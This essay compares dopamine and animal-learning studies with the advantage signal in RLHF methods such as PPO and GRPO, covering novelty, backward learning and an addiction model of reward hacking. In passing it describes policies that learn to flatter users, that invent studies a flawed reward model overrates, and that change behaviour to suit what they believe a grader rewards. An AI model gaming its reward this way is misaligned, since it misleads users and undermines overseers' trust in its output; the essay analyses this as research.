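Recordings from mice raise a problem for the idea that a single signal combines reward and novelty. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017) measured the activity of dopamine axons in several parts of the striatum while mice learned whether an odour predicted water or nothing.

Dopamine fibres in the tail of the striatum, at its rear end, responded strongly to new odours, and the response faded over 30 presentations. Fibres in the ventral striatum showed no detectable response to a new odour, even the first time. They began to respond only once an odour had come to predict water, which took more than a week in untrained mice. Their response to the water itself shrank as the mice came to expect it, and their activity dipped when the expected water didn't come.

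The ventral striatum thus followed the temporal-difference pattern without a novelty bonus. The fibres in the tail also responded to a quiet tone and to a puff of air, which mice dislike. Their activity didn't dip below normal when expected water didn't come. They seem to respond to anything that might matter, good or bad. Menegas and colleagues conclude that it may be better to describe novelty responses separately from reward prediction error.

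This seems to conflict with the human scans, which found a novelty bonus in the ventral striatum. The mice smelled odours without making choices, while the people were picking options that might win money. The scans also measured blood flow, which reflects more than dopamine. Either difference, or the difference in species, could explain the disagreement, but neither experiment tested this. If the mouse result holds more generally, dopamine is more like training methods that keep novelty and task reward separate than those that add them into one number.

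### Novelty and surprise

Researchers in this area often use "novelty" and "surprise" interchangeably, though the two are calculated differently. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) defines something as novel if memory contains no experience of it, and as surprising if it differs from what one expected. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a fridge that has gone for repair. If your flatmate sent it off without telling you, the empty space in the kitchen is surprising. If you knew about the repair, the kitchen still looks new, but you aren't surprised.

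Xu and colleagues turn this into two measures. In an experiment with 11 pictures, the novelty of picture $s$ after $t$ steps is

$$N(s) = -\log\frac{C(s)+1}{t+11}$$

where $C(s)$ is how often it has appeared. After 100 steps, a picture has a novelty of 0.8 if it has appeared 50 times, 2.9 if it has appeared five times and 4.7 if it has never appeared. Surprise depends instead on how probable the picture was, given the previous picture and the button the person pressed. A familiar picture is surprising if it follows a button that has always led somewhere else. Among artificial bonuses, visit counts and RND aim to measure novelty, while the error of a forward model measures surprise. Reward prediction error is different from both, since a new or unexpected picture produces none if it changes neither the reward nor the prospect of one.

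In the experiment, 12 people pressed buttons to move between pictures until they found a goal. They needed 118 steps on average the first time, while random choices would have taken about 10,000. They got better at avoiding dead ends before they had found any reward, and a model that seeks novelty explained their choices better than models that seek surprise or uncertainty. Surprise instead made people learn faster when the experimenters secretly swapped two pictures. Seeking novelty was a good strategy in this experiment because the pictures near the goal were the ones people had seen least. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether people would also seek novelty where it was useless.

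### A noisy television for people

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added to a similar task a region that offered novelty but contained no goal. Participants moved between pictures by choosing one of three buttons and had to reach a goal five times. The route to the goal went through six pictures. At the fourth, one button led to a picture drawn at random from a set of 50. From there, two buttons led to another random picture from the set, like changing channels on a television, and the third led back to the route.

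As with static, an artificial explorer that seeks surprise would keep returning to this region, while one that seeks information gain would eventually stop. One that seeks novelty would also keep returning, because each of the 50 pictures appears so rarely that it stays less familiar than the pictures on the route.

Participants knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Everyone found the same one, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters randomly decided how much this goal was worth for each person. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 found the 2-franc goal, 19 the 3-franc goal and 17 the 4-franc goal. Those with 2 francs had good reason to keep looking, while those with 4 francs had none.

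Before people found a goal, the share of their steps in the random region rose by about 14 percentage points from the first half of the search to the second, while the share in dead ends fell by about as much. After finding the goal, the 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and their searches didn't get shorter over the remaining four rounds. The 4-franc group explored least, but some members still spent time in the random region even though they had already found the best reward.

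Poor memory of the route doesn't explain this well. When participants drew a map at the end, at least 75% of them correctly drew any given link on the way to the last picture before the goal, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then compared models that differed only in what they rewarded. The model that rewarded novelty best explained most participants' choices, followed by the one that rewarded information gain. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of individual choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% for guessing. It has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers say it summarizes what people did but may not match how they think.

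The 2-franc and 3-franc groups are weaker evidence that people like useless novelty than they seem, because they knew a better goal existed and it might have been in the random region. This explanation doesn't work for the 4-franc group, but its members explored much less. However, the researchers excluded four people as inattentive because they took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, and three of these were in the 4-franc group. If some of them were keen explorers, the true effect is larger. The task also didn't charge for extra steps, so people lost only time by exploring.

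Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the random region to endless scrolling on social media, where each swipe brings something new. The region is less like static, which people may well ignore. Their result doesn't mean that people always prefer novelty to learning. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars let people move freely between environments with noisy but learnable sequences of events. People were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress in learning it, and both expected progress and novelty influenced where they went next. These participants were free to explore, while those in Modirshanechi and colleagues' study were searching for money, and it is unclear whether the same mechanisms drive both kinds of exploration.

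## Where does the comparison with the brain break down?

The comparison between dopamine and the advantage in RLHF depends on the claim that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. Neuroscientists are now debating that claim intensely, and Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either greatly improve the temporal-difference model or abandon it. RLHF also differs from animal learning in ways that don't depend on the outcome of this debate.

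### Learning backwards from a reward

In the temporal-difference model, an animal learns forwards. It sees a light, predicts juice, and corrects the prediction if things turn out differently. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, propose that animals learn backwards instead. When something important arrives, the animal searches its memory for what came before. It learns how often the cue $c$ preceded the reward $r$, and then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often the reward follows the cue:

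$$p(r\mid c) = p(c\mid r)\,\frac{p(r)}{p(c)}$$

Suppose a light comes on 40 times in a day and juice comes 10 times, 8 of them after the light. The light came before the juice 80% of the times juice arrived. Multiplying that by 10/40, the ratio of juice deliveries to lights, gives 20%, the chance that juice follows the light.

In this account, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), dopamine signals whether an event's causes are worth learning. In many classic experiments, including blocking, that signal looks just like a prediction error. Jeong and colleagues therefore designed eleven tests for which the two accounts make different predictions, and measured dopamine release in the mouse nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum.

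In the simplest test, untrained mice got drops of sugar water at random moments, 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, whereas the prediction error should be largest for the first drops and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good. The response was also larger after a long wait than after a short one, although a reward that comes sooner than expected should produce a larger prediction error.

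In another test, a tone announced sugar 3 seconds in advance, and the researchers then permanently lengthened the delay to 9 seconds. A later reward is worth less, so the response to the tone should have fallen. The mice adjusted their licking, but the dopamine response showed no significant change. When the sugar stopped coming, the mice stopped licking, but the tone still triggered dopamine release. ANCCR explains this because the backward association changes only when a reward arrives.

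### Ten times the wait, a tenth of the rewards

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found a rule that is harder still to fit into the usual models. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and got sugar water about a second later. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and had 50 a day, while another waited 600 seconds and had six. The researchers counted a mouse as having learned once it reliably licked at the tone, before the sugar came. They later added groups with other gaps:

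| Gap between trials | Pairings needed to learn | Gap × pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

The total time mice took to learn hardly changed as the gap between trials grew from 30 to 600 seconds. Removing nine trials out of ten didn't slow learning, because each remaining trial taught the mice ten times as much. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after fewer pairings, 36 with a 60-second gap and 3.6 with a 600-second gap. In a separate experiment, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of pairings needed to a third.

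Models that learn trial by trial don't predict this. With a fixed learning rate, each pairing removes the same fraction of the error, so 50 pairings an hour should teach far more than six. The temporal-difference model can be extended so that the animal also expects reward while it waits. Long waits lower that expectation and make the tone a bigger surprise. Burke and colleagues tried many settings of such a model, but even the best needed more total time when the rewards were further apart.

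The rule follows from ANCCR. The animal updates its backward association only when a reward comes, but it tracks the overall rates of cues and rewards all the time. Bayes' rule works only if both estimates cover the same stretch of the past. To average over the last hour, an animal should give each reward about a fiftieth of the weight if it got 50 rewards, and about a sixth if it got six.

The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, but 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per trial as the original 60-second group. Leaving them in the apparatus for another 55 minutes didn't help. Extra tones followed by nothing didn't slow down the 600-second group. Extra drops of chocolate milk slowed it only a little, which suggests that learning depends on the time between rewards of the same kind.

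The most surprising result came from rewarding only half of the tones, which doubled the time between rewards but not between tones. The mice then needed 45 rewards to learn, rather than the roughly 91 expected from the time between tones. They needed about as many tones as before. They showed a dopamine response to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip when sugar was missing appeared only after about 107. In the standard model, an animal should register missing sugar as soon as it starts to predict sugar.

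The rule was less accurate with an hour between trials, when mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3. The task is also very simple, and Burke and colleagues suggest that repetition matters more when an animal has to distinguish similar sounds or learn a difficult movement. Several researchers worked on both this study and the 2022 one, so replications from other laboratories would be very useful.

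The updates in PPO and GRPO don't depend on how much time passes between rewards. GRPO does give rare successes a stronger push, but not enough to fully make up for their rarity. In a large group where a share $p$ of rollouts score 1 and the rest score 0, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 3 if 10% succeed and 9.9 if 1% succeed. Making successes ten times rarer therefore makes each one count 3.3 times as much, so the total push from successes falls to a third, whereas in the mice it stayed the same.

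### Errors about things other than reward

Dopamine also responds to prediction errors that have nothing to do with reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) played rats pairs of neutral cues, with A always before B and C always before D, and never followed them with food. At first, every cue released dopamine. The responses faded over 12 trials, and faster for B and D, which the rats could predict from the cue before. When the researchers reversed the order in another group, the responses to B and D came back at once, so the rats had not simply got used to the sounds of B and D.

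The rats had learned from these pairs. After B had come to predict food, they also went to the food port when they heard A, even though food had never followed A. The result is hard to reconcile with the recordings by Menegas and colleagues, who found no response to new odours in the ventral striatum of mice. The species and recording methods differed, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

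An action prediction error is the difference between what an animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, argue that dopamine carries such errors and that animals learn from them. This signal could strengthen a habit because the animal keeps repeating it, whether or not the habit brings a reward.

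The advantage in RLHF contains neither kind of error. The closest equivalent is the earlier training on text, when the model learns from its mistakes in predicting the next token and no token is worth more than another. Fine-tuning a model on its own past responses also strengthens whatever they contain, which is how OpenAI thinks the goblins spread. So if dopamine signals errors in general, its counterparts occur in several stages of training, including RLHF.

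### The case for prediction errors

Defenders of the prediction-error account accept that it needs changes. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original form "probably too simple". They argue that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain three findings that are difficult for the original: dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward, responds to sensations and movements, and affects which action the animal chooses. They add that other findings seem to require a fundamentally different explanation.

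The steady rise shows how such a repair works. An animal that fully expects a reward should have no prediction errors on the way to it. But if value climbs more and more steeply near the goal, each step adds more value than the last, so the error grows.

ANCCR also has trouble explaining older results. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes an experiment by its author's group in which researchers suddenly teleported mice that were moving towards a reward in virtual reality. Jumps towards the reward briefly raised dopamine, and jumps away lowered it. A temporal-difference error rises and falls in the same way, because it measures the change in value from one moment to the next. Jeong and colleagues claimed that ANCCR reproduces the result, but the essay's author ran their code and disagrees.

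In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) tested the two accounts against each other. Mice learned that odour A led to water three times in four. Some mice then got extra water without warning, while others got the same extra water after a new odour, C. Odour A came before half of all rewards in both groups, so a purely backward measure is the same for both. But only the mice that got extra water without warning licked less at odour A, and their dopamine response to A fell much more than in the other group.

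The temporal-difference models that fit these results include what the mouse expects between trials. If water can arrive at any moment, that expectation is higher, and odour A adds less to it. A simpler version, in which the mouse times the whole task perfectly, wrongly predicted a drop in both groups. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), says the study reaffirms the classic account. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* responds for the other side, suggesting that mice may treat odours A and C as alike. Every announced reward would then still follow what the mouse treats as the same odour, which would protect the association with A.

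Both accounts can therefore fit Qian and colleagues' result with an added assumption about how the mouse represents the task, so the reward-interval rule is the more informative evidence for now. Burke and colleagues got a rough fit by scaling the temporal-difference model's learning rate by hand, but nothing in the model justifies this scaling.

Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, raise a different objection, about how neurons could run the algorithm. The algorithm can learn that a sound predicts juice seconds later only if the brain already tracks the time since that sound. The brain doesn't know in advance which sounds will matter, so it would need a separate clock for every one. Cone et al. propose that the brain instead learns the timing along with the association. A language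 model avoids this problem because text comes in tokens, and PPO's value network can make a prediction at each one.

The advantage is a prediction error because developers wrote its formula that way, and none of these results can change that. If ANCCR is right, dopamine does not signal a prediction error.

### What RLHF does differently

Animals learn throughout their lives, but a language model's training usually ends before people use it. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that brief bursts of dopamine drive an animal's current behaviour as well as its learning. Nothing computes an advantage for a deployed model, so praise from a user can't set off anything like such a burst. The praise reaches the model as text and can change its next reply only in the way other text does. If developers collect the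 praise as ratings, it affects a later version of the model. A chatbot that becomes more flattering over one conversation is therefore responding to the conversation, not being reinforced by RLHF.

Credit assignment is also much coarser in GRPO. A mouse in Burke and colleagues' experiment had one tone to connect with the sugar, while GRPO applies one score to every token in a response. If only five of 500 tokens were responsible for a high score, training also reinforces the 495 that had nothing to do with it.

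A mouse's own body determines how rewarding sugar is, whereas a reward model learns from the judgements of people, who usually aren't affected by the results. For example, someone can prefer a confident medical answer without taking the medicine. The reward model is also separate from the policy, so developers can replace it and train the same policy towards the opposite behaviour. Researchers who want to know why a policy flatters users would first examine the reward model and its data, but an animal has no such separate part to inspect or replace.

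RLHF has no hunger or satiety either. Burke and colleagues restricted their mice's water so that sugar water stayed attractive, and Qian and colleagues had to check that their mice weren't simply full. Dudhabhate and Costa mention an experiment in which making one reward less desirable immediately lowered the dopamine response to it. A frozen reward model gives identical responses the same score, however often the policy repeats them. This is part of why one habit can dominate a policy's output, as the word "galactic" did in the short stories written by Baldo and colleagues' model. The evolving penalties in Baldo and colleagues' work act a little like satiety imposed from outside.

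### Wanting and liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking from wanting, which people usually treat as one thing called reward. Liking is the pleasure of tasting sugar, for example, and wanting is the motivation to get it, which sugar or a cue for it can trigger. Berridge and Terry Robinson found that rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless fed. When sugar is put on their tongues, though, they still lick their lips much as other rats do. On this view, dopamine matters far more for wanting than for liking, so even in animals a dopamine burst is poor evidence of pleasure.

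Neither wanting nor liking has an established counterpart in a language model. The reward model's score is a poor match for liking because it is another network's estimate of what raters would choose, and the policy normally doesn't receive it as input. A high probability is also a poor match for wanting. If a policy opens 60% of its replies with "Okay", that number only describes how often it will write the word. Wanting in Berridge's sense would be a state inside the network that makes the model pursue something by different means in different situations and that changes with need.

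The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured comes closer, because the models changed their behaviour to match what they believed a grader rewarded. But beliefs about graders and the ability to act on them are enough to produce this behaviour. The researchers didn't test for a dopamine-like signal, and their results don't imply one.

### Is reward hacking like addiction?

*Addiction as a disorder of belief* explains why it is tempting to see addiction as a failure of reward prediction, in which the response to a drug doesn't fade as the response to an expected reward should. A. David Redish turned the idea into a model in 2004. He assumed that a drug adds an amount $D$ to the error directly, and that learning can never push the error below $D$. For a single step without discounting,

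$$\delta = \max\big(r + D - V,\; D\big)$$

where $r$ is the real reward and $V$ the value the animal has learned so far. Take a learning rate of 0.5, a real reward of 1 and a $D$ of 0.5. The table compares the learned value of the drug with that of an ordinary reward, and with that of a reward which the evaluation simply overrates by 0.5:

| Times taken | Ordinary reward | Overrated reward | Drug |
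|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 25.6 |

The overrated reward and the drug start out the same. But the overrated reward's value levels off at 1.5, because the animal learns to expect that much and the prediction error disappears, while the drug's value keeps rising by 0.25 with every dose.

A flawed reward model overrates some responses. Suppose it gives an extra point to any response that contains an apology. As with the invented studies, GRPO reinforces the habit less as it becomes universal, whereas the drug in Redish's model would keep reinforcing it.

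If a monkey's juice stops coming, the next error is strongly negative and the prediction falls. But the model's habit of apologising can persist even after the developers notice it and correct the reward model so that each apology loses a point. If all four responses in a group apologise, their scores and the group's average fall by the same amount, so every advantage is still zero. The correction works only through the rare groups that include a response without an apology. In PPO, the apologies would usually get negative advantages until the value network adjusted to the new scores. A KL penalty also pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour, but its strength is limited by $\beta$.

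A feature that varies in amount, such as the number of items in a list, behaves more like the drug. If each item adds 0.1 points, responses with 5, 6, 7 and 8 items get advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and responses with 50, 51, 52 and 53 items get the same advantages. The push towards longer lists doesn't weaken with repetition, and this escalation is the strongest argument for the addiction comparison.

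Even here, the cause is different, because each additional item does raise the score and the policy isn't overestimating the reward it receives. The growth stops when more items no longer raise the score, when responses reach the length limit, or when the KL penalty outweighs the gain. The calculation also tests only Redish's version of addiction, and leaves out craving, withdrawal and continued use despite harm to oneself, which are part of what people usually mean by the word.

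### Why a wrong score doesn't wear off

The effect of novelty fades with repetition, so it does not explain why a policy keeps producing overrated responses, although people sometimes describe the attraction that way. In Costa and colleagues' rats, the dopamine response to a neutral cue shrank within a dozen presentations, and exploration bonuses are designed to shrink in the same way. A bonus of $1/\sqrt n$ for the $n$-th response of a kind falls from 1 point to 0.01 by the 10,000th response, for a total of about 199 points. Over the same 10,000 responses, a frozen reward model that overrates each one by one point adds 10,000 points.

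Another difference is that a novelty bonus depends on how rarely the policy has done something, whereas the reward model's error depends on which responses people compared to train it. After the policy has invented many studies, inventing another is no longer novel, but the reward model is frozen and has learned nothing from them.

A reward model can also rate unfamiliar responses too low or too high. Training makes the underrated ones rarer and the overrated ones common, so the overrated ones soon stop being new. The policy usually ends up producing less varied responses than it did at the start, whereas a preference for novelty would make them more varied.

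### Which conclusions carry over

Some inferences from animals to RLHF are sound because they depend only on the arithmetic of prediction errors. A fully predicted outcome produces no learning, accurately predicting a wrong evaluation doesn't correct it, and an agent that never tries an option can't learn its value. The formulas are enough to check these claims, which would hold even if dopamine turned out to signal something else.

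Findings that depend on the biology need separate evidence before anyone applies them to a language model. For example, the reward-interval rule in thirsty mice does not imply that spacing out rewards makes RLHF more efficient, because the algorithms contain nothing that would produce the effect. Predictions that a model will build up tolerance, tire of a reward or relapse also need separate evidence.

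The claim that RLHF-trained models feel a pull towards reward goes furthest beyond the evidence. It is inferred from a similarity between two learning rules, although dopamine's link to pleasure is doubtful even in rats. Comparing learning rules can't show whether language models have feelings. Whether a model pursues reward is a separate question about behaviour, which researchers can test without reference to dopamine by changing what the model believes about its grader.
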